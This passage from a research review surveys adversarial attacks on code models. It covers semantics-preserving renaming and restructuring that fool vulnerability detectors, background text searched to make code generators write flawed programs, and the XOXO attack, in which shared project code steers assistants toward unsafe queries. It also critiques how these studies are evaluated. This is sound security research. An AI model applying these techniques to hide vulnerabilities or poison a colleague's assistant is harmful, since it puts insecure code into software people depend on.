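The choice of attacker model can affect how long an attack takes without changing the query count much. When Duan and colleagues replaced OpenChat-3.5 with GPT-5-nano in attacks on CodeBERT, the number of queries to the target model changed by less than 3%, but the attacks took 30% to 57% longer.

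AdvCodeGen's resource use is harder to estimate because Jung and colleagues don't report requests, tokens or time. Its four steps need at least four requests. If each step needs a separate request for every block, a function with eight blocks would need 32 requests, before any retries.

### Three ways to average queries

Even the number of target queries can mean different things. Suppose an attack succeeds on 50 functions with 100 queries each, then fails on another 50 after 1,000 queries each. It has used 55,000 queries, and a paper could report any of these averages:

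- 100 queries, counting only the successful attacks
- 550 queries, dividing the total by all the functions attacked
- 1,100 queries, dividing the total by the number of successes

Duan and colleagues use the second average. The first excludes queries spent on failed attacks, so it can make an attack appear to need few queries even if it uses many on difficult functions before giving up.

Yang, He and colleagues propose scoring attacks by their success rate divided by their average number of queries. HogVul scored highest on this measure in six of nine tests. But the measure can favor a weak attack that stops early. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time with ten queries scores ten times as high as one that succeeds 90% of the time with 900.

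### HogVul: combining names and structure without a language model

HogVul searches with particle swarm optimization, a method in which many candidate solutions move through the search space and share what they find. Each of its 20 candidates, or particles, is a set of renamings. A particle's next move depends on its previous direction, the best renamings it has found itself and the best that any particle has found:

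new velocity = ω × old velocity + C₁ × (own best − current) + C₂ × (swarm's best − current)

The weights ω, C₁ and C₂ change during the search, so particles explore independently at first and later gather around the best solution. Since a variable can't move halfway between two names, HogVul converts the velocity v into a probability of changing the name, 1 / (1 + e^(−v)).

When the renaming search stops improving, HogVul switches to structural changes, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or a `switch` into a chain of `if` statements. It starts these from the best program found so far, and can switch back to renaming later. (The published for-to-while rule has the same problem with `continue` as AdvCodeGen's.)

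Across three datasets and three detectors, HogVul's success rate averaged 87.5%, compared with 61.1% for ALERT and 62.2% for DIP, a classical attack that inserts dead code. On the two projects from a held-out fourth dataset, HogVul succeeded 90% to 96% of the time with the same settings.

The paper also includes a comparison that is missing for AdvCodeGen and STRIKE, in which each attack gets the same total number of queries. With 30,000 queries on Devign, the results were:

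| Attack | Functions attacked | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HogVul | 436 | 88.18% | about 384 |
| DIP | 135 | 70.74% | about 96 |
| ALERT | 76 | 66.05% | about 50 |

HogVul found more than seven times as many adversarial rewrites as ALERT for the same number of queries. It also had the highest success rate at the smaller totals of 5,000 and 10,000 queries.

On BigVul, HogVul's reported success rates are higher than AdvCodeGen's for all three detectors that both papers tested, and DIP's are at least close:

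| Detector | AdvCodeGen | DIP | HogVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 67.82% | 67.65% | 75.29% |
| CodeT5 | 72.33% | 72.32% | 84.76% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 14.37% | 56.00% | 90.00% |

The AdvCodeGen column comes from a different experiment, and ALERT's results show how much a change of experiment can affect the results. If the set-up in the HogVul paper is easier for every attack, AdvCodeGen might do much better there. But the table gives no reason to think an attack needs a language model to reach success rates of this size.

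SLODA, a classical attack that changes whole statements, outperformed HogVul in the paper's additional comparison on Devign. It succeeded against CodeBERT 91.52% of the time, compared with 87.79% for HogVul.

### SVulAttack: using only the detector's label

In *Shield broken*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built SVulAttack to attack detectors that return only a label. It estimates a detector's confidence and each statement's importance from similarities between programs, then uses a greedy or genetic search to combine changes that should preserve the program's behavior.

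With the genetic search, SVulAttack succeeded against LineVul 49.0% of the time. The reported relative improvements of 150.0% over DIP and 240.3% over CODA imply that those attacks succeeded about 20% and 14% of the time. Both attacks did far better in the HogVul paper, which suggests that classical searches perform much worse without access to the probabilities, although the detectors and data also differ.

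Like SVulAttack, AdvCodeGen needs only labels, so SVulAttack would be a fairer comparison for it than ALERT. Jiang and colleagues also tested SVulAttack on four closed models: GPT-5 nano, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

### A benchmark of renaming searches

Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, compared seven renaming searches using the same lists of names. They tested CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on authorship attribution, clone detection, vulnerability detection and recognizing which problem a program solves. With names chosen in ALERT's way, the averages were:

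| Search | Success rate | Queries, compared with greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 49.28% | 6.2 times |
| PWVS (greedy, with repeated ranking) | 46.13% | 1.3 times |
| Beam | 46.10% | 1.8 times |
| CodeAttack (greedy, with limits on change) | 46.03% | 5.4 times |
| RNNS (greedy, ranking by trial names) | 45.76% | 1.1 times |
| Greedy | 45.14% | 1 |
| MHM | 38.00% | 7.1 times |

The ratios are more useful than the query counts, which seem too high to be calls per program. Greedy search averages 24,916 queries, and with 30 names per variable, a typical program would need about 800 variables to reach that number.

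Six of the seven searches had success rates within about 4 percentage points of each other, so more elaborate searches gained little from their extra queries. The order in which a search tried the variables mattered even less. With beam search, the best ranking beat a random order by about 2 points.

The list of candidate names had a larger effect. Wen and colleagues also chose names by comparing vectors for the whole program instead of for the name alone, which raised greedy search's success rate from 45% to 51%. However, they kept 90 candidates per variable with this method and only 30 with ALERT's, so some of the gain may come from having more names to try. With greedy search, random strings succeeded 46% of the time, about as often as ALERT's names, and needed a quarter of the queries. But three developers flagged 97% to 100% of the random names as unnatural, compared with 6% to 10% of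 the names chosen in ALERT's way.

The most successful attack combined the genetic search and RNNS, both using the new lists of names. It succeeded 61.41% of the time, compared with 47.78% for ALERT. That gain of almost 14 points is about the same as the gain from adding a language model's structural changes to STRIKE's renaming. The targets and tasks differ, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but a better renaming search might improve an old renaming attack as much as a language model would. The combined attack also uses more queries than either search alone, since it runs the second search on any program where the first one fails.

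### ADVSEL: discarding candidates before the query

Another way to reduce the number of queries is to predict which changes are worth testing. In *Cost-effective adversarial attacks against Code LLM with model attention*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that successful changes shift the target's attention more than failed ones do, and that the direction of the shift matters. Their system, ADVSEL, adds two small models to an existing attack. One estimates how much a change would shift the target's attention, and the other estimates whether the shift would lead toward a wrong answer. The attack then sends only the most promising changes to the target.

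In tests with three attacks, five target models and four tasks, ADVSEL reduced target queries by 35% to 43% and lowered the success rate by less than 1%. Running time fell by only about 21%, presumably because running the two small models took up some of the time saved on queries. STRIKE's attacker model also takes time that its query count doesn't include.

ADVSEL doesn't depend on where the changes come from, so it might also work with a language model's rewrites. It would reduce queries to the target model, but the attacker model would still have to write every rewrite, including the ones ADVSEL discards.

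### What a fair test would hold equal

Neither Jung and colleagues nor Duan and colleagues compared their attack with HogVul, SVulAttack or the best pair of renaming searches, possibly because the papers appeared within about a year and a half of each other. Language-model attacks therefore remain untested against some of the strongest alternatives.

A fair comparison would run every attack against the same trained detectors, including some that are accurate on ordinary code. Each attack would start from the same correctly classified functions and receive the same kind of detector output, and its rewrites would have to pass the same validity checks. The classical attacks would use their recommended numbers of candidates, or the researchers would tune every attack with equal effort.

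Researchers also need to compare attacks at more than one budget, because an attack that leads after 50 queries may fall behind after 1,000. They could plot each attack's success rate against the number of queries, and again against total time or money, including requests to the attacker model. STRIKE's results suggest that its success rate would level off early, because in some cases larger search settings raised its queries by two to four times with little gain in success.

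STRIKE lacks a control in which an ordinary program makes the structural changes, which would help measure the language model's contribution. In another version of the attack, the money for attacker-model requests could go to extra renaming queries instead. Papers should also report the raw numbers of queries, requests and tokens so that readers can calculate the cost themselves, because prices change quickly.

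## Attacks on models that generate code

An attack on a vulnerability detector succeeds if it makes the detector's single answer wrong. Changing a code generator's output doesn't necessarily make it worse, because the generator writes a whole program and many different programs can be correct.

Suppose a developer has `count_above` in a project and asks a coding assistant to write `count_below`, which counts the numbers smaller than a limit. A good answer would be:

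```c
int count_below(int *values, int n, int limit)
{
    int count = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (values[i] < limit)
            count++;
    }
    return count;
}
```

An attacker could change the wording of the request, or rewrite the code that the assistant reads along with it, which here is `count_above`.

### What counts as a success

Researchers use three main criteria, and a small change to `count_below` can meet each of them:

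| Change in the answer | Effect | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A `while` loop replaces the `for` loop | None | Changed completion |
| `<= limit` replaces `< limit` | Counts numbers equal to the limit | Failed test |
| `i <= n` replaces `i < n` | Reads past the end of the array | Introduced weakness |

A changed completion is the easiest criterion to measure, but like the BLEU criterion for summaries, it also counts harmless differences. Failed tests are better evidence, as long as the tests cover the mistake. The third criterion is the hardest to meet if researchers also require the program to work. The version with `i <= n` could pass ordinary tests, so detecting it requires a separate security test.

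Code generators produce output partly at random, so the same request can yield a good program once and a flawed one the next time. Some researchers remove most of this randomness by setting the model's temperature to 0. Others generate several programs and count the attack as successful if any of them is flawed. But if a model writes flawed code 10% of the time without an attack, at least one of five programs will be flawed 41% of the time. The comparison therefore requires generating the same number of programs without the attack.

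Another difficulty with rewording a request is that someone has to judge whether the new version means the same as the original, because equivalence has an exact definition for programs but not for English sentences.

### DeceptPrompt: searching for harmless-looking text

An early attack on the request came from Wu, Liu and Xiao (2023), in *DeceptPrompt*. It leaves the task as written and adds background text that doesn't mention security. A genetic search chooses the wording of that text:

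1. The researchers take a working program from the target model and edit a particular flaw into it. This is the program they want the target to write.
2. ChatGPT paraphrases a handwritten passage to give 100 versions, each ten sentences long.
3. The search adds each version to the task and measures how likely the target is to write the flawed program.
4. The best versions survive. The others exchange sentences, borrow words from better versions, and occasionally go back to ChatGPT for another paraphrase.

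The search runs for 150 rounds and tries to make this score as low as possible:

L = α × L(working part) + β × L(flawed part)

Each term measures how far the target's predictions are from one part of the desired program, and α and β set the balance between them. Splitting the score helps the search look for the flaw without losing the rest of the function. To compute the score, the attacker needs the target's token probabilities, which many services don't provide.

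ChatGPT supplies the starting material, but it paraphrases a version with a probability of only 0.01, or about one version per round. Ordinary programs make most of the later changes. EaTVul divides the work similarly.

Wu and colleagues tested 40 tasks covering 25 types of weakness, with five programs per task. The table shows how often at least one program had the intended flaw:

| Target | No added text | Text found by the search |
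|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 0% | 62.5% |
| StarChat-15B | 10% | 40% |
| WizardCoder-15B | 10% | 42.5% |
| WizardCoder-3B | 22.5% | 50% |

The average gain is 38 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives an improvement of 50%, which is closer to the average success rate after the attack. CodeLlama scored zero partly because the researchers kept only tasks for which it had written code without the flaw.

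These results compare the chosen text with no text. Ten sentences of irrelevant background might make a small model write worse code even without a search to choose them, so some of the gain may come from distraction.

The researchers also checked only loosely whether the programs worked. They looked for flaws with pattern matching and by hand, and reported that almost none of the flawed programs behaved incorrectly. But one of their published successes is a C function that wouldn't compile because it uses `arr.length`, which C arrays don't have.

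### Three secure-coding methods under altered prompts

Several research groups have tried to make code generators write safer programs. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, tested whether three of these methods hold up when the prompt changes:

- SVEN adds learned vectors to the input of CodeGen, an older code model, to steer it toward secure code.
- SafeCoder is a version of CodeLlama-7B with extra training on security examples.
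- PromSec has GPT-3.5 Turbo write code, repairs the flaws that an analysis tool finds, and uses the repaired code to improve the prompt.

GPT-4o wrote the altered prompts from instructions for each kind of change. It did not run a search, so the results of one attempt did not guide the next. One change turned a comment into an informal question like one a student might ask. Another inverted security advice, for example by changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation".

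The effects were moderate on the measures that each method's developers had used. The security rate of SVEN's 2.7-billion-parameter model fell from 93.7% by 9 points with informal questions and by 13 points with inverted advice. SafeCoder's rate fell from 89% to 86% and 81%, respectively, while PromSec's rose from 88% to 90% and 95%.

Those measures don't require the code to work. Tessa and colleagues therefore ran all three methods on CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks with tests for both function and security. These are the shares of expected programs that passed both:

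| Method | Original prompts | Informal questions | Inverted advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 5.8% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| SafeCoder | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| PromSec | 13.3% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

By contrast, CodeQL, a static analysis tool, found no flaw in 98.5% of PromSec's programs with the original prompts and 99.6% with informal questions. But the share of programs that didn't work rose from 60% to 76%. Code that has lost its main function may no longer contain a recognizable flaw.

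Most of the failure occurred even with unaltered prompts. The models that SVEN and SafeCoder build on are weak at programming by current standards, and the 2.7-billion-parameter version of SVEN solves only about 12% of ordinary HumanEval problems on its first try. The joint results don't include the same models without their security methods, so they can't show how much protection the methods gave.

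Some of the decline came from missing programs. With informal questions, SafeCoder produced 46% of the expected programs, down from 73%. Among the programs it produced, the share that CodeQL classified as safe fell only from 88% to 82%. For SVEN, that share rose from 84% to 89%.

The paper's headline range of 3% to 17% comes from a stricter rule, under which a program has to pass two analysis tools, GPT-4o and the tests. No more programs can pass this rule than pass the tests alone, but the reported rates are higher under the rule. SafeCoder scores 10.2% under the strict rule and 3.0% on the tests. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the strict rates almost match the rates from GPT-4o alone, which suggests that the calculation left out the other checks. The test results in the table are safer to use.

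Inverted advice is also a poor test of robustness, because a model that stops validating input when a comment tells it to is following an instruction, even if an unwise one. The informal questions come closer to a rewording that keeps the same meaning, and they lowered every method's joint score.

### XOXO: renaming the code that an assistant reads

Coding assistants often add code from elsewhere in a project to the developer's request. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examined seven assistants and found that all of them did this automatically and none let developers view, limit or log the added code. Someone who can edit shared code could therefore influence what an assistant writes for a colleague.

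The attack makes only semantics-preserving changes to the shared code. In a demonstration, renaming one variable led GitHub Copilot to suggest an unsafe database query instead of a safe one. The researchers reported the problem to the vendor, which addressed it before they submitted the paper.

The main experiments use a simplified simulation of this situation. Each prompt presents three solved problems, chosen at random from the same dataset, as functions from the same project. It then asks the model to solve a new problem using their naming conventions and style. The results therefore don't come from real projects with several files, and the instruction to imitate the other functions could make their names matter more than usual. But a real assistant would probably choose code that is more relevant to the task, which could increase that code's influence.

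A parser finds the names in the three functions, and the replacements come from a public collection of Python code, so no language model writes the changes. The search treats the possible changes as a Cayley graph, in which each point is a combination of reversible moves and each line adds or undoes one move. If `count_above` is in the prompt, renaming `limit` to `cutoff` leads from the original to a neighboring point, and changing the name back returns to the original. Renaming both `limit` and `values` leads to a point two steps from the original.

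The map is far too large to explore completely, so the search has two stages:

1. It tries single renamings and has the target write the requested program each time. If a program fails, the attack ends. Otherwise, the search records the target's confidence.
2. It combines the renamings, beginning with those that left the target least confident, and tests the result after each addition.

A classifier's confidence is the probability of one label. For a generated program y with T tokens, the search uses the average log probability:

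confidence = (1/T) × Σ log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

Suppose the original prompt gives a confidence of −0.10, renaming `limit` lowers it to −0.14, and renaming `values` lowers it to −0.12. The second stage starts by renaming `limit` and then also renames `values`. Štorek and colleagues found that combining two harmful renamings usually lowers confidence further than either does alone.

The attack succeeded about 84% of the time at making eight models write code that failed a test, averaged over two sets of Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Only problems that the model had originally solved counted. The guided search uses both stages, and the unguided search uses only the first:

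| Target | HumanEval+, unguided | HumanEval+, guided | MBPP+, unguided | MBPP+, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 92.0% | not tested | 98.4% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | not tested | 81.8% | not tested | 40.7% |
| Six open models, average | 74.6% | 79.8% | 91.4% | 92.6% |

The unguided search changes only one name, so a single renaming was usually enough. Using the target's confidence to combine renamings added about 5 points on HumanEval+ and 1 point on MBPP+. The attack on Claude couldn't use the model's confidence because Anthropic's service doesn't provide token probabilities.

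Many of the bugs caused few test failures. For 49% of the HumanEval+ problems, at least one model wrote a faulty program that still passed more than 90% of the tests. A developer who tried a few ordinary inputs could easily miss such a bug.

Introducing a security weakness was harder, because the code had to pass every functional test and fail a security test. The average success rate was about 52%, and the attacks used roughly 2,900 to 5,900 queries each, compared with 20 to 501 for ordinary bugs. The models' scores before the attack are all multiples of 4%, which fits a set of only 25 tasks. Claude solved 40% of them, so the attack's 40% success rate against Claude probably means it worked on four tasks out of ten. In the three cases the paper examines closely, the model left out a protective check instead of adding something obviously dangerous.

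Štorek and colleagues describe the changed code as highly natural because its measured similarity to the original is usually above 98%. That measure has the same weakness as the measures that `lemur` would pass. In one of their examples, a function that writes a welcome message is named `configuredtargets`, which a reviewer would probably question.

### A classical baseline for language-model attacks

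The XOXO search also works on classifiers, which allows a rough comparison with the attacks in earlier sections. On clone detection with CodeBERT, it succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 19% for ALERT and 43% for RNNS, another renaming search. STRIKE reached 42% on clone detection, but with a different detector and test samples, so the gap between it and XOXO doesn't show which attack is better. The gap is still another reason to test language-model attacks against stronger renaming searches than ALERT.

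For code generation, the natural next experiment would have a language model suggest the new names or restructure the surrounding functions, with the same number of queries to the target model as the unguided search. That search already succeeds so often on MBPP+ that a better attacker could not improve much there, so the security tasks, or GPT-4.1 on MBPP+, would give a more useful comparison.

The researchers also tried adversarial fine-tuning and found that it didn't help. They attacked the training data, added the resulting rewrites to it, retrained the models and ran the attack again from the start, which the tests of AdvCodeGen and STRIKE didn't do. The attack then succeeded more than 99% of the time against CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, slightly more often than before. Against CodeT5+, its success rate fell from 98% to 87%, and it needed about 2.5 times as many queries.

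However, all three models were vulnerability detectors and were only about 62% accurate on ordinary code. The experiment doesn't show whether the same training would protect a model that writes code.

### One rewording or hundreds of attempts

The 84% success rate measures how often the search found at least one renaming that caused a bug, which can be much higher than the share of renamings that cause one. If each renaming had an independent 1% chance of causing a bug, a search with 100 attempts would succeed 63% of the time, and one with 500 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. A developer who renamed one variable for ordinary reasons would face a 1% risk.

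The model's randomness also inflates the attack's measured success rate. At a temperature of 1, the attack on Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B succeeded 99.6% of the time on HumanEval+, up from 51% at a temperature of 0. The model writes a different program on each attempt at temperature 1, so some of the failures counted as successful attacks would have occurred with the original names. Repeating the unchanged prompt the same number of times would show how many.

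Studies of ordinary sensitivity change each prompt once and measure the average effect. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025; not the EaTVul group) classifies changes by location (the code, the task description or the comments) and by size (a character, a word, or a whole sentence or statement). It tests six models with one to eight billion parameters.

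Their main measure of damage is the relative drop in the share of problems solved:

drop = (share solved before − share solved after) / share solved before

These are the median drops on HumanEval when the change was in the code:

| Model | Character | Word | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| CodeGen-2B, Python version | 1.5% | 5.9% | −0.8% |
| CodeGen-2B, multilingual version | 9.6% | 17.4% | 13.3% |
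| GPT-J 6B | 2.4% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| InCoder-1B | 17.7% | 15.3% | 11.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 16.7% | 12.0% | 12.7% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that word-level changes do the most harm and statement-level changes the least. Word-level changes do the most harm in four of the six models here, but the finding about statement-level changes is less consistent. The paper relies mainly on the raw share of problems solved after the change, which makes statement-level changes look less harmful. Most of these changes seem to have been made to prompts that already contained part of the solution, and the models solved more of those problems even before the change.

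Adding dead code hurt performance much more than most renamings did. On MBPP, it lowered the share of problems solved by 29% for Llama 3 and by 59% to 93% for the other five models.

Formatting can matter just as much. Changing the indentation raised CodeLlama's score on HumanEval from about 19% to 56%. Its ordinary score was evidently low because of a formatting problem, so the small drops from other changes are weak evidence of how well it understands code.

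When an attack changes the task description, the choice of toolkit seems to affect the model's score more than the size of the change does. On MBPP, three kinds of word change from a toolkit called ReCode lowered Llama 3's score by 1% to 8%. Three kinds of word change from another toolkit, OpenAttack, lowered it by 40% to 45%, and so did a character-level change from OpenAttack. The similar results from OpenAttack's different methods suggest that a shared step, such as putting the altered description back into the prompt, may have caused some of the drop.

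Some of the alterations also changed the meaning of the descriptions. The researchers checked a sample of 381 altered prompts by hand and found that ReCode usually preserved the meaning, while OpenAttack sometimes made the request less coherent. If a model writes the wrong program after such a change, the prompt may not have contained enough information to determine the right one.

*Brittlebench* (2026), a study of ordinary prompt changes, found that word-level changes made HumanEval scores almost collapse because models copied the altered words into their code. The resulting programs couldn't run, whether or not the models had interpreted the problem correctly.

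In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) propose measuring how much a request must be reworded before the generated code fails. They call this operational robustness, meaning reliability under natural variation rather than resistance to an attacker. Their method makes many versions of a request, sorts them by distance from the original, and tests the closest ones first. If the versions differ from the original by 1, 3, 4 and 7 words, and the model succeeds on the first two but fails on the third, the largest safe distance is 3 and the smallest distance to failure is 4.

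Averaging these distances over many tasks gives two scores for a model. Neither score depends on an attack budget the way a success rate does, because the method keeps making new versions until one fails. Paul and colleagues found that models tolerated less rewording on complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multi-threading.

### Which models the evidence covers

Many recent studies still test old models. Paul and colleagues revised their paper in November 2026, but its targets are Gemini Pro, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon 7B. The only commercial models that *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (2026) tests are GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The share of vulnerable programs rose from 3.5% to 37.4% in that study, but the most effective technique was to give the model an insecure instruction. Subtle cues succeeded only 17.5% of the time. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) also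 gives models insecure instructions, placed in code comments within the prompt, and tests only models with downloadable weights.

*Usability as a Weapon* (2026) tests the newest code generators in these experiments: the chat versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. It adds requirements that make secure code less convenient, such as a demand for simplicity. Requests for simpler code and similar qualities succeeded 56% to 61% of the time, and requests for particular functions 82% to 86%. Forcing a direct choice between convenience and security succeeded even more often. These additions change what the developer is asking for, so the results measure how models handle competing demands rather than whether they treat equivalent requests alike.

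Even these models date from 2025. *3DCodeEdit* (2026), a benchmark for editing 3D programs, lists Gemini 3 Flash as released on December 17, 2025, before Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. The newest generator tested on changes that preserve the code's meaning is GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested newer models on a related task, predicting what a program does after renaming and other edits that preserve its behavior. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99% on the original programs. On the edited ones, GPT-5.2 fell to about 76%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed between 96% and 98%. Predicting what a program does is different from writing one, but such a wide gap between two models with the same original score makes it risky to assume that newer code generators share GPT-4.1's weaknesses, or that they no longer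 have them.
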